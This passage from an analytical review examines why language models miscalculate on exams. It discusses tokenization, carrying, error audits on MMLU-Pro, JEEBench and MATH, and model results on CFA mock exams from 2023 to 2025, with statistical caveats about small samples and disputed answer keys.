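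*Tokenization counts* (2024) tested two older models on addition problems with and without commas in the numbers. Adding commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. The errors without commas followed regular patterns, which suggests that the models were calculating systematically but had trouble aligning the digits. The effect was smaller in larger models. It should matter little for most exam questions with short numbers, because a number of up to three digits fits into one token.

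Carrying is also difficult for models because they normally write the first digit of the result first, whereas people add from right to left. For example, 566 + 433 is 999, but 567 + 433 is 1000. Changing the last digit of one number changes every digit of the answer, so the model must work out all the carries before it writes the first digit. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) cites evidence that models look only a short way ahead for carries. It explains addition errors as a kind of faulty rounding, in which the model represents the carry as a continuous quantity that sometimes falls on the wrong side of the boundary between two digits.

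Multiplication involves more carrying than addition. The carry is at most 1 when two numbers are added, but it can be much larger in long multiplication, where a column can contain several products. Zhang and Graf (2025), in *Mathematical Computation and Reasoning Errors by Large Language Models*, gave four models ten multiplications of two five-digit numbers, three times each. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 got all 30 right, and GPT-4o got only 2. Errors often occurred at the end, when a model added up the partial products. DeepSeek-V3 got 28 right, but DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, got only 4. Zhang and Graf attribute R1's low score to excessive reflection on intermediate steps. With only ten different problems, this is weak evidence about reasoning models in general, but it shows that training a model to reason does not guarantee better arithmetic.

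Researchers do not yet agree on how large models calculate. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes evidence that models combine many rules of thumb and other evidence that they process numbers digit by digit in a more orderly way. *All for One* (2025) reports that, in mental arithmetic, the final calculation happens at the last token of the problem, which receives the necessary information from the tokens before it. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), a small model trained only on multiplication, with a space before each digit of the answer, learned to represent the carry at those spaces. A network of this type can therefore learn to carry explicitly, but the training text of large models does not force them to.

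A model that can calculate a sum may still fail to notice that a written sum is wrong. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) tested four small models (1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters) on short solutions to addition problems. Three of the four usually noticed when a solution contradicted itself, for example by stating that 5 + 8 = 13 and then that Jane has 16 apples. They had much more trouble when the solution gave 16 in both places. All four models could calculate every sum correctly, but when Qwen-2.5-1.5B was given pairs of solutions, one correct and one with the same wrong number in both places, it judged only about 12% of the pairs correctly.

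Bertolazzi and colleagues traced the checking to parts of the middle layers that compare numbers in the text with each other. The correct sum became available only in higher layers, too late for the comparison. In support of this explanation, Qwen-2.5-1.5B detected far more of the consistent errors when they copied its internal state from layer 22 into layer 1.

This could be one reason why a wrong intermediate result survives in longer calculations. However, the experiment covered only single-digit additions in small models that gave an immediate verdict. A model that writes out a check can redo the sum in new text, where the result is available to all its layers.

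### From long procedures to exam questions

Most exam calculations take only a few steps, so errors compound little if the model is accurate at each step. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time would answer 99% of one-step questions and 95% of five-step questions correctly, a gap of 4 points. At 95% per step, the gap would be 18 points. If exam steps were as easy for GPT-5 as adding values to a running total, the gap would be about 0.04 points, too small for any exam to detect. But exam questions also require a model to choose a formula, convert units and ignore irrelevant figures, so artificial tasks probably overstate its accuracy per step on exams.

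The results on MAWPS, the set of short word problems, suggest that compounding was not the main cause of the large gaps in older models. When the largest PaLM answered directly, it did much worse on multi-step problems than on one-step ones. Independent errors at each step would produce a difference that large only after about 14 steps, and the problems have far fewer. The gap also disappeared when PaLM wrote out its working.

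Self-conditioning is also less of a problem in an exam if the tester starts a new conversation for each question, because the conversation then contains none of the model's earlier wrong answers. If the tester asks many questions in one conversation, or several questions about one case, earlier mistakes could affect later answers. It is unknown whether an early slip in the working for a single exam question makes further slips more likely. Nam and colleagues used MMLU-Pro and GPQA questions with smaller models, but they inserted complete wrong answers, not faulty steps.

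Models probably reach right answers through wrong steps more often in exams than in artificial procedures. Panda and colleagues required the final number to match to three decimal places, but in a multiple-choice exam, a model whose result is 1% off can usually still pick the right option. Its score will therefore overstate how many of its calculations were correct.

Controlled tests cannot show how often models choose the wrong formula or misread an exam question, because the prompt specifies the calculation. Finding that out requires reading the models' wrong answers to real questions.

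## Expert review of GPT-4o's wrong answers on MMLU-Pro

In an error audit, people (or a model) read a sample of wrong answers and assign each one a cause. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) includes one for GPT-4o, which then had the highest score on the paper's new test. Expert reviewers attributed 39% of 120 wrong answers to reasoning, 35% to missing knowledge and 12% to calculation. These percentages depend on which questions the test contains, which answers the reviewers read and how they chose between causes, so the small share for calculation doesn't show that calculation questions had stopped being a problem by 2024.

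### A test built from questions that small models missed

MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, with up to ten options each. To make it, Wang and colleagues ran eight small models, with 6 to 13 billion parameters, on the original MMLU. They removed the 5,886 of 13,937 questions that more than four models answered correctly. They then added problems from a science website and two university-level collections. GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra wrong options, and experts checked the answer keys and options.

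The filter removed 57% of the history questions but only 16% of the mathematics questions, so it increased the share of material that small models do badly on. Mathematics, physics, chemistry, engineering and computer science made up 18% of the questions before the filter and 24% after it. The added problems raised this share to 43%, which is why an equals sign appears about four times as often in MMLU-Pro as in MMLU.

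The filter also distorts comparisons between subjects. Suppose a strong model scores 90% in both history and mathematics on the original MMLU, and gets all the removed questions right. On the remaining questions, it will score 77% in history and 88% in mathematics, an 11-point gap created by the filter.

### Four wrong answers

The reviewers blamed calculation for 12% of the 120 errors, or about 14 (95% confidence interval about 6% to 18%). Calculation was clearly a less common cause than reasoning or knowledge, but chance could explain which of those two was more common. The remaining causes were failing to choose an option (5%), misunderstanding the question (4%), faulty text generation (2%), a wrong answer key (2%) and failed answer extraction (1%).

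The published example of a calculation error concerns a moth's scent, C₁₈H₃₄O₃, leaking through a pinhole. GPT-4o correctly used Graham's law, by which a gas escapes at a rate inversely proportional to the square root of its molar mass. But it calculated the molar mass as 18 × 12 + 34 × 1 + 3 × 16 = 218, instead of 298. This gave 0.45 units instead of 0.38, and 0.45 happened to be one of the options.

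In one example of missing knowledge, GPT-4o had to find the focal length in water of a lens whose focal length in air is 10 inches. The refractive index is 1.53 for the lens and 1.33 for water. The correct formula divides the lens's index by the water's and subtracts one, which gives about 0.15, but GPT-4o subtracted one index from the other and got 0.20. Its result of 26.5 inches was not an option, so it picked the nearest one, 25.2 inches. The correct answer was 35.2 inches.

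In the reasoning example, GPT-4o had to calculate the force needed to pull a piston until the water beneath it boils at 70°C. That force depends on the atmospheric pressure minus the water's vapour pressure. GPT-4o added the two and got 9.3 kilonewtons, which matched no option. After a second failed attempt, it chose 7.2, citing "the confusion in the problem statement", while the answer key gave 4.86.

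The last two errors are very similar, since in both GPT-4o combined the relevant quantities with the wrong operation. Another reviewer could reasonably have classified the lens error as a reasoning error and the piston error as a lack of knowledge.

A fourth example is harder still to classify. Someone buys a $1,650 car with $50 down and $1,840 in instalments over two years, and the question asks for the annual interest rate. GPT-4o treated the loan as $1,650 instead of $1,600, which the reviewers attributed to a lack of financial knowledge. But it also solved its own equation wrongly, getting 15% a year when a $1,650 loan with those instalments implies about 10.7%. The answer key, 14.4%, is doubtful too. It comes from an approximation, while the standard loan formula with the right principal gives 13.8%, which lies between the options of 13.3% and 14.4%.

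The "other" causes can also include calculation failures. On a question about the weight of cross-bred mice, GPT-4o calculated 33.75 grams instead of the correct 22.5, then repeated the same lines until it reached the length limit. The reviewers recorded the cause as faulty generation.

Five of the six published examples are numerical questions, yet only the moth question is labeled a calculation error. The 12% is therefore the share of errors caused by miscalculation, not the share made on calculation questions. Wang and colleagues picked the examples as illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate how often errors on numerical questions get other labels.

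### Why the shares cannot establish a gap

Even the share of errors that fall on calculation questions would not show that those questions are harder, because that share depends on how common they are in the test, as it does on the UK medical exam. If 12 of 100 errors were miscalculations, the model would have miscalculated on 20% of the calculation questions in a test with 60 of them, but on 2% in a test with 600.

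The audit doesn't report how many questions of each type there were or how many of them GPT-4o got right, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate for each type. It can be used to estimate how much miscalculation lowered the overall score. GPT-4o got 27.4% of the whole test wrong, and the audit attributed 12% of the wrong answers it reviewed to miscalculation. If that share holds across the test, miscalculation accounts for about 3 percentage points, with a range of roughly 2 to 5. Perfect arithmetic would therefore have raised the score from 72.6% to about 76%, if nothing else had gone wrong on those questions.

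### Scores by subject

Subject scores count right answers. The table gives scores for the six subjects that Wang and colleagues report in their main results, all with chain of thought.

| Subject | Questions | Removed from MMLU by the filter | Llama-2-70B | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1,351 | 16% | 26.8% | 62.8% | 76.1% |
| Physics | 1,299 | 27% | 28.2% | 61.0% | 74.7% |
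| Engineering | 969 | 38% | 23.5% | 35.9% | 55.0% |
| History | 381 | 57% | 45.9% | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Law | 1,101 | 35% | 28.6% | 51.2% | 51.0% |
| Psychology | 798 | 55% | 59.0% | 78.3% | 79.2% |

Llama-2-70B, an open model from 2023, scored 19 points lower in mathematics than in history, while GPT-4o scored 6 points higher in mathematics. GPT-4o's 6-point difference is barely distinguishable from chance (the interval runs from about 1 to 11 points), and the filter may account for all of it. The 25-point change between the two models is much more certain, because both were tested on the same filtered questions. Most of the change came from mathematics. GPT-4o scored 13 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo in mathematics, but only 2 points higher in history and no higher in law.

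Training can reverse the order even in a small model. InternMath-7B-Plus, which specialises in mathematics, scored 48.3% in mathematics and 19.2% in history.

Engineering is an exception to the reversal. Wang and colleagues attribute its low scores to new questions that require complicated derivations and multi-step calculations. About 93% of the engineering questions come from the science website, and reviewers found 483 wrong answers and 862 unsuitable questions in the material from that site. Reviewers may have missed other faulty questions, so calculation probably doesn't fully explain the low scores.

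Based on these scores, GPT-4o missed about 320 mathematics questions and 540 law questions. A random sample of 120 errors, the number audited, would contain about 12 from mathematics and 20 from law, where there is little to calculate. This mix partly explains the small share of calculation errors.

By September 2026, the best overall score had reached 92.38%, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, according to Vals AI's public ranking, *MMLU Pro* (2026). Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because scores no longer separate them. Its overall score is the average of 14 subject scores, so it can hide a weak subject. A model that scored 70% in law could still reach 92.38% by averaging about 94% in the other 13 subjects.

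Subject scores published in 2026 for slightly older models show a much wider reversal than GPT-4o's. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Test-Time Scaling of Divergent-Convergent Reasoning* that gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from 2025, scored 93.5% in mathematics, 68.8% in engineering, 66.2% in history and 54.4% in law. Its mathematics score is 27 points higher than its history score, a larger gap than the filter created in the example above.

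The pattern is similar on the original MMLU, which did not go through the filter. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that Qwen3-32B scored higher in college physics than in professional law under all four test conditions. The gap was 14 points in one condition (73.5% against 59.5%) and more than 26 points in the other three. GPT-3 had scored near chance in physics and only somewhat better in law.

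In some tests without answer options, models still score lower in mathematics and physics than in the humanities. *BLUEX v2* (2026) reports average marks for 21 models on written questions from Brazilian university entrance exams: 7.29 out of 10 in mathematics, 7.42 in physics, 8.32 in history and 8.52 in philosophy. Models differed more in mathematical reasoning than in any other skill, so weaker models may account for much of the low mathematics average. Graders may also mark essays more generously than equations.

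### Two other classifications

*Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* describes an audit that included right answers. Arora, Singh and Mausam (2023) built its test, JEEBench, from 515 mathematics, physics and chemistry problems in the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. A little over half are multiple-choice, and the rest require a number. They read GPT-4's chain-of-thought solutions to 100 randomly chosen problems and sorted them as follows:

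- 34 had a conceptual error, meaning that GPT-4 failed to retrieve a concept or fact it needed.
- 15 had a grounding error, meaning that it had the right concept but did not turn it into the right equations.
- 30 had a computation error, in algebra or arithmetic.
- 1 misunderstood the problem.
- 20 were perfect.

Because the sample includes correct solutions, we can calculate how often GPT-4 failed at each stage. If the stages come in the order concept, equations, computation, then 50 solutions reached computation without an error, and 30 of those (60%) failed there. Conceptual errors were the most common overall, but GPT-4 failed to retrieve the concept in only 34% of solutions.

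Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, used a finer scheme with 21 classes to classify 583 wrong answers that Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, gave to MATH problems. The most common class, with 77 cases, was applying a theorem where its conditions did not hold or mishandling its conclusion.

| | MMLU-Pro | JEEBench | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
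| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-4 | Llama-3.3-70B |
| Solutions with a recorded error | 120 | 80 | 583 |
| Missing knowledge or concepts | 35% | 42.5% | 5.5% |
| Calculation, including algebra | 12% | 37.5% | 23.2% |

The shares for calculation range from 12% to 37.5%, but they don't measure the same thing. Only 61 of the 135 calculation errors on MATH were numerical, or about 10% of the 583 answers. The others were mistakes in algebra, counting or comparing sizes. MATH covers a single subject, mostly at school level, so models rarely lack the knowledge it requires. Yoshida and colleagues also left out problems on which the model reached the 1,024-token limit, which probably removed some of the longest calculations.

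### How the labelling rule changes the result

Arora and colleagues recorded only the first error they noticed in each solution. This avoids counting the consequences of a mistake as further mistakes, but it undercounts causes that occur later. For example, if 40% of a model's solutions contain a conceptual error, 40% independently contain a computation error, and the conceptual error always comes first, reviewers will record 40 conceptual errors but only 24 computation errors per 100 solutions, although the two are equally common. Yoshida and colleagues avoided this problem by allowing several labels per solution, so their shares add up to more than 100%.

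Another rule is to ask whether a calculator would have fixed the error. Wang and colleagues give a similar reason for separating calculation from reasoning: many AI systems can hand calculations to a calculator or Python. A calculator would have fixed the error in the moth question, because replacing 218 with 298 gives the keyed answer. It would not have fixed the errors in the lens and piston questions. Nor would it have fixed the one in the car loan question, because correct arithmetic on the wrong principal gives 10.7%, and the nearest option is 10%.

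Arora and colleagues tested this remedy by giving a later version of GPT-4 functions for adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, but its score on JEEBench fell from 30.3% to 27.4%. The model sometimes called functions that did not exist or passed invalid inputs. More importantly, most of its computation errors were in manipulating symbols, such as squaring an expression incorrectly, which a basic calculator can't help with. They did not test a computer algebra system, which might have helped, because the exam doesn't allow candidates such help.

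To prevent the errors they had found, Yoshida and colleagues wrote a prompt telling the model to check the problem's conditions and the validity of each step. These checks target error classes that account for about half of all the labels. On 4,300 problems, Llama's wrong answers fell only from 1,111 to 1,079. Qwen3-32B's fell from 692 to 443, but just asking it to pay attention had already cut them to 596.

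### Would other reviewers agree?

The usual measure of agreement between two reviewers is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much two reviewers agree beyond chance, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Chance agreement is how often they would match if they assigned labels at random with the same overall frequencies. With the MMLU-Pro audit's percentages, it is 0.39² + 0.35² + 0.12² and so on, or about 29%. If two reviewers gave the same label to 70% of the errors, kappa would be about 0.58.

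Neither Wang and colleagues nor Yoshida and colleagues report kappa or any other measure of agreement between reviewers. The interval from 6% to 18% accounts only for sampling error in choosing the 120 answers, so the full uncertainty is larger. The calculation share would not change if reviewers disagreed about whether an error was one of reasoning or knowledge, but it would change if they disagreed about cases like the car loan. If reviewers had moved seven more answers into the calculation class, its share would have risen from 12% to about 18%.

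People agree much more on simpler judgements. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025), four people read replies to multiple-choice questions and recorded which option the model had chosen. Their average kappa was 0.985.

### Errors that come from the test

Programs are less reliable than people at identifying which option a model chose. The scoring program for MMLU-Pro searches each reply for set phrases, and if it finds none, it picks an option at random. About one in ten of these replies therefore counts as right, and the rest count as wrong whatever their working.

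Missing selections, faulty generation, failed answer extraction and wrong answer keys together account for 10% of the errors in the audit, or about 12 answers, nearly as many as the reviewers attributed to calculation.

Answer extraction fails more often on STEM questions. Molfese and colleagues tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on a corrected part of MMLU. When the models wrote out their reasoning, pattern matching found no answer in 11.3% of replies to STEM questions and 5.3% of replies to humanities questions. When the prompt required a fixed answer format, the failure rate was under 1% for both subject groups.

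This difference had little effect on the gap between subjects here, although it could easily create a false one. With pattern matching, the models scored 44.5% in STEM and 52.7% in the humanities, a gap of 8.2 points. With a language model trained to extract answers, they scored 47.2% and 55.0%, a gap of 7.8 points. Many of the STEM replies probably contained no answer to extract, because replies were limited to 512 tokens.

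An extraction model can introduce the opposite error by answering the question itself. Molfese and colleagues gave one such model replies that did not settle on any option. For one type of reply, it still returned a letter 58.9% of the time, and 68.2% of those letters were correct. An extraction model that does this could credit the tested model with calculations the tested model never finished.

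Wrong answer keys account for a larger share of a model's apparent errors as the model improves. In the audit, they accounted for about 2% of GPT-4o's errors, or roughly 0.5% of all MMLU-Pro questions. Claude Fable 5.1 is marked wrong on 7.6% of the test. If it answers the questions with wrong keys correctly, they would account for about 7% of its apparent errors. This estimate rests on two or three answers in the audit, so the true share could be several times larger or close to zero.

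## Mock financial analyst exams from 2023 to 2025

To find out whether a weakness fades in later models, testers have to give the same kind of exam to successive generations, because an audit of one model's wrong answers can't show this. Since 2023 they have done so with mock exams for the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) program, a three-level qualification for investment professionals.

Level I has 180 separate questions on ten topics, including quantitative methods, accounting, bonds and professional ethics. According to *THaLLE* (2024), the average pass rate over ten years was 41%. Level II has 88 questions about 22 cases, many of which include tables of figures. Level III has both case-based multiple-choice questions and written-answer questions. All the multiple-choice questions have three options, so a blind guess is right one time in three. The CFA Institute, which runs the exams,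 doesn't publish past exams, so researchers use mock exams from the Institute or commercial publishers.

### ChatGPT and GPT-4 in 2023

In *Can GPT models be Financial Analysts?*, Callanan, Mbakwe and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 on five Level I and two Level II mock exams. They found that 42.4% of Level I questions needed a calculation, with shares by topic ranging from 0.7% in Ethics to 70.5% in Quantitative Methods.

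Answering directly, ChatGPT scored 58.8% on Level I overall and 53.9% in Quantitative Methods, while GPT-4 scored 73.2% and 78.0%. Only ChatGPT, the older model, scored lower in Quantitative Methods than overall. GPT-4's worst topics were Portfolio Management (63.7%) and Financial Reporting (68.2%).

Topics with more calculation were not reliably harder. The rank correlation between a topic's share of calculation questions and the model's accuracy was about −0.2 for ChatGPT and −0.3 for GPT-4, and with only ten topics, either could easily be due to chance. ChatGPT scored highest (71.4%) on Corporate Issuers, which covers how companies raise and use money, although 59.3% of that topic's questions needed a calculation.

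Chain of thought lowered both models' scores in Quantitative Methods, to 50.0% for ChatGPT and 76.0% for GPT-4. The drops are surprising after the large gains on word problems in 2022, but they amount to only three or four questions for ChatGPT and about two for GPT-4, out of about 88. Across all of Level I, chain of thought lowered ChatGPT's score by 0.8 points and raised GPT-4's by 0.8.

Callanan and colleagues read every case in which a model was right when answering directly and wrong with a chain of thought, to find out why chain-of-thought prompting had helped so little. They assigned each case one of four causes. Knowledge errors include using a wrong formula, while calculation errors are slips made with the right formula. In a reasoning error, the model had the necessary knowledge but over-reasoned or added a requirement that was not in the question. In an inconsistency, all the working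 was correct but the model chose a different option from the one it had worked out.

| Model (Level I) | Cases | Knowledge | Calculation | Reasoning | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 58 | 32 (55%) | 10 (17%) | 5 (9%) | 11 (19%) |
| GPT-4 | 28 | 14 (50%) | 8 (29%) | 3 (11%) | 3 (11%) |

The paper reports only percentages, so these counts are inferred from them. GPT-4 almost never used a wrong formula, so its errors on calculation questions were usually in the arithmetic. ChatGPT often got both the formula and the arithmetic wrong.

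Callanan and colleagues suggest that a model lacking some piece of knowledge does better to guess, because once it writes down a false assumption, the rest of its answer builds on it. Chance may instead explain some of the cases. A model that guesses among three options is right a third of the time, and if it answers the same questions again by a different method, it will lose some of those lucky answers and gain others. Judging by the totals, this probably happened often. If the 58 cases come from one pass through the 900 questions, ChatGPT must also have gained about 51 right answers from chain of thought, which nobody classified, because its score fell by only about 7 questions.

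The inconsistencies may come from an OpenAI feature that the researchers used to get replies in a fixed structure. They suspected that the model sometimes filled in its answer before writing the working, which would make those replies direct answers with an explanation added afterwards.

### Nearly perfect scores in 2025

In *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (December 2025), Patel, Chen and colleagues tested nine models on 980 questions, with 540 from Level I, 176 from Level II and 264 from Level III. Gemini 3.0 Pro had the highest Level I score, 97.6%, and GPT-5 had the highest Level II score, 94.3%. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives the 97.6% as a Level II result.) They also retested ChatGPT, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the old and new models can be compared on the same questions.

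The table shows how many Level I errors four of the models made with a chain of thought. The numbers of calculation questions were derived from the published shares.

| Level I topic | Calculation share, 2023 study | Calculation share, 2025 study | Questions in 2025 (calculation) | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 0.7% | 0.0% | 81 (0) | 24 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
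| Quantitative Methods | 70.5% | 39.5% | 43 (17) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Economics | 50.6% | 12.2% | 41 (5) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Financial Reporting | 57.7% | 33.3% | 66 (22) | 14 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Corporate Issuers | 59.3% | 19.5% | 41 (8) | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Equity Investments | 52.5% | 28.4% | 67 (19) | 11 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Fixed Income | 43.0% | 30.8% | 65 (20) | 18 | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| Derivatives | 20.7% | 20.9% | 43 (9) | 9 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
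| Alternative Investments | 36.4% | 13.9% | 36 (5) | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Portfolio Management | 38.3% | 24.6% | 57 (14) | 8 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| All | 42.4% | 22.0% | 540 (119) | 103 | 51 | 18 | 28 |

Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4 also made no errors in Quantitative Methods. But in Ethics, GPT-5, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 had error rates of 4% to 15% at Level I and 17% to 46% at Level II. Patel and colleagues conclude that advanced reasoning models appear to have overcome the quantitative weakness that *The State of the Art of Large Language Models* (Mahfouz, Callanan and colleagues, 2024) reported in earlier models.

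GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, also made no errors in Quantitative Methods once the prompt asked for a chain of thought. A model therefore did not need training to reason at length to answer these 43 questions correctly.

The Level II ethics questions require several inferences but no arithmetic. In one, an analyst and his supervisor build an investment model for their own use and offer it to their employer, who doesn't need it. They then accept an outside firm's offer to buy it and tell their employer about the sale. GPT-5 answered that both had broken the rules by not obtaining written consent beforehand. According to the answer key, showing the employer the model first and disclosing the sale was enough. If such questions are typical, multi-step questions still caused errors in 2025, but not because of arithmetic. The evidence is limited, since the 24 ethics questions at Level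 II come from only about six cases.

Prompting for a chain of thought no longer made a consistent difference on multiple-choice questions. It raised GPT-5's score by 0.6 points at Level I and lowered it by 1.7 points, or three questions, at Level II. Gemini 3.0 Pro did slightly worse with it at all three levels, and Grok 4 did slightly better at two.

On the written answers at Level III, the same prompt raised Gemini 3.0 Pro's score from 86.6% to 92.0% and Grok 4's from 71.2% to 80.2%, but did not improve GPT-5's. OpenAI's o4-mini marked these answers, and automatic markers tend to favour long replies, so some of the gain may be due to length. Written answers separate models better than multiple-choice questions do. *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (2025) tested 23 models on Level III and found that the best ones had similar multiple-choice scores but quite different essay scores.

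### The exam changed too

GPT-4's error rate in Quantitative Methods with a chain of thought fell from 24% in the 2023 study to 12% in the 2025 study, and ChatGPT's fell from 50% to 19%. The error rate fell by 24 points from GPT-4 in 2023 to GPT-5 in 2025, but half of that fall also occurred for GPT-4 itself, so something other than a new generation of models must account for that half.

The two studies may have tested different versions of ChatGPT. Patel and colleagues used a version from January 2024, after the 2023 study by Callanan and colleagues. Their GPT-4 version dates from June 2023 and could be the one used in the earlier study.

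Changes in the exam may explain the difference between the two studies' results. In 2024 the CFA Institute moved basic calculations out of the curriculum into preparatory reading, and the share of Level I questions that needed a calculation was 42.4% in the first study and 22.0% in the second. The first study used mock exams from AnalystPrep, a commercial publisher, while the second used the Institute's own practice material for Levels I and II.

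By a rough calculation, the new mix of questions could explain nearly all of GPT-4's improvement in Quantitative Methods and much, but perhaps not all, of ChatGPT's. If GPT-4 had made all its 2023 errors in that subject on calculation questions, it would have missed 34% of those questions (24% divided by 70.5%). With calculation in only 39.5% of the questions, the same failure rate would give an overall error rate of about 13%, almost exactly what the later study found. The same calculation for ChatGPT gives 28%, compared with an actual 19%. These estimates are upper limits on the effect of the mix, since both models presumably missed some conceptual questions too.

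The results for whole exams suggest another cause. When answering directly at Level I, ChatGPT scored 58.8% in the first study and 58.9% in the second, and GPT-4 scored 73.2% and 73.3%, so the newer exams were no easier overall for models that gave only a letter. With a chain of thought, ChatGPT's score rose from 58.0% to 64.4% between the two studies, and GPT-4's rose from 74.0% to 80.9%. GPT-4's score also rose from 61.4% to 69.9% at Level II, where the share of calculation questions had changed little (45.5% and 40.9%).

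One would expect this pattern if the reply format in 2023 had sometimes made the models answer before working through the problem. GPT-4o's results fit this explanation. It scored 88.1% on Level I with a chain of thought when Mahfouz and colleagues tested it on 2024 exams, and 90.6% on the 2025 study's exams, a much smaller change.

The lighter calculation load very probably explains part of the drop in quantitative errors, and better use of chain of thought may explain another part. The data can't separate these two effects because the 2025 study breaks errors down by topic only for chain-of-thought answers.

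Comparing models within the 2025 study avoids these difficulties. GPT-4 missed five of the 43 quantitative questions and GPT-5 missed none, so they differ on five questions, all in GPT-5's favour. Under McNemar's test, the probability of a split at least that uneven between equally good models is 2 × (1/2)^5, or about 0.06. For ChatGPT, which missed eight, it is about 0.008. GPT-5's improvement on ChatGPT is therefore clear, but its improvement on GPT-4 in this topic narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold. Across Level I as a whole, the improvement on GPT-4 is clear, with errors falling from 103 to 18.

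Some of the newer models' advantage could also come from training on the questions. The mock exams are behind a paywall, but Patel and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrases or discussions of them may have entered the training data.

### No errors in 43 questions

A model that scores 100% on a small test may still fail on other questions. Miller's formula for the standard error works well for mid-range scores, but it is useless here because it gives a standard error of zero when p = 1.

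A better approach is to ask how high the true error rate could be before a perfect score became implausible. A model with a true error rate e answers n independent questions without a mistake with probability (1 − e)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for e gives the upper limit:

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 43 questions, the limit is 6.7%. A model that gets one question in fifteen wrong would still get a perfect score on a 43-question test about one time in twenty. Dividing 3 by the number of questions gives nearly the same limit (3/43 is 7.0%).

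*FinExam-10K* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses another method, the Wilson interval, for small samples of financial exam questions. With no errors in n questions, the interval's upper end is 1.96²/(n + 1.96²), or 8.2% for 43 questions. This upper end is higher mainly because a two-sided 95% interval leaves only 2.5% of the probability above it.

Guessing further raises the maximum possible rate of calculation failures. With three options, a model that guessed after failing the calculations on 10% of the questions could have an error rate of only 6.7%.

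Six models in the study had a perfect score in Quantitative Methods (DeepSeek-V3.1 was the other), and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed one question. Luck is therefore less likely to explain all of these scores, but six perfect scores aren't six times as much evidence as one, because the models all answered the same 43 questions. If those questions were easy, every model's score would have been higher as a result.

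The contrast with Ethics is therefore uncertain for the best models. GPT-5 missed 4 of 81 ethics questions and none of the 43 quantitative ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.30 by Fisher's exact test). Claude Opus 4.1 missed 12 ethics questions, and its difference is much harder to attribute to chance (p ≈ 0.008).

The quantitative results at Level II come from only 12 questions, all of which the models released in 2025 answered correctly. For eight of the nine models, however, the Level II errors listed by topic add up to less than the stated total (21 against 24 for Grok 4, for example), so a few errors are missing from one or more topics.

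### Calculation questions outside Quantitative Methods

Of the 43 quantitative questions at Level I, only about 17 needed a calculation. The others covered topics such as when a statistical test applies. A model that makes no errors on 17 questions could still have an error rate of up to 16%.

Quantitative Methods also contains only a small part of the exam's arithmetic. About 119 of the 540 Level I questions needed a calculation, and about 102 of those were in other topics. Financial Reporting, Fixed Income and Equity Investments had more calculation questions than Quantitative Methods did.

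GPT-5 made 14 errors outside Ethics and Quantitative Methods. The topic table does not show how many of those were on calculation questions, so GPT-5 could have a sizeable weakness in calculation or none. If all 14 were on calculation questions, it missed 12% of those questions and 1% of the others, a gap of nearly 11 points. If none were, it missed no calculation questions and 4% of the others.

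A topic's name can also suggest arithmetic that a question doesn't require. At Level III, GPT-5 missed 9 of the 12 multiple-choice questions in Performance Measurement, as many as ChatGPT and more than GPT-4, which missed 4. The one question that Patel and colleagues print from this topic requires no calculation, though the topic's name suggests arithmetic with investment returns. The question is about whether an investment account's benchmark, the index used to judge its results, is suitable. Candidates are given four pieces of information, including a beta of 1.02 (a measure of how closely the account moves with the benchmark) and a tracking error of 15%, and have to decide which of them are signs of a poor benchmark.

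GPT-5 correctly noted that the account held less than the benchmark's weight in most of its investments. It also cited the benchmark's higher risk than the account over the past month, but according to the answer key this is normal for an actively managed account. This is an error of judgement. The topic has only 12 questions, probably from three cases, so the 95% interval for GPT-5's error rate on it runs from about 47% to 91%, and a single case with doubtful answer keys would change the result considerably.

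### A key that a finance teacher might dispute

GPT-5's only Level I error in Corporate Issuers appears to be on a question about a theorem by the economists Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller. Their Proposition I holds that, without taxes, a firm's total value doesn't depend on how much of its money comes from debt and how much from shareholders. The question asks which of three statements is most accurate according to this proposition:

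- A firm can create value by changing its mix of debt and equity.
- Any rise in the cost of equity must exactly offset the greater use of cheaper debt.
- Shareholders demand a higher return as debt increases, to make up for the added risk.

The first statement contradicts the proposition. Choosing between the other two is harder because both are true. Suppose a firm's overall cost of capital is 10% and it can borrow at 6%. With no debt, shareholders require a return of 10%. If the firm replaces half its equity with debt, the average cost stays at 10% only if shareholders require 14%, because half of 6% plus half of 14% is 10%. Shareholders demand a higher return as debt increases, and the increase exactly offsets the cheaper debt.

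GPT-5 chose the exact offset. It explained that the average cost must stay constant under Proposition I, while Proposition II covers the higher return that shareholders demand. The key's answer is the higher return. Patel and colleagues classify GPT-5's error as a misapplied concept and say that it chose the wrong focus. But GPT-5's answer is at least as defensible as the key's, because the offset follows directly from the proposition named in the question, and the official explanation also includes the point that the overall cost of capital doesn't change.

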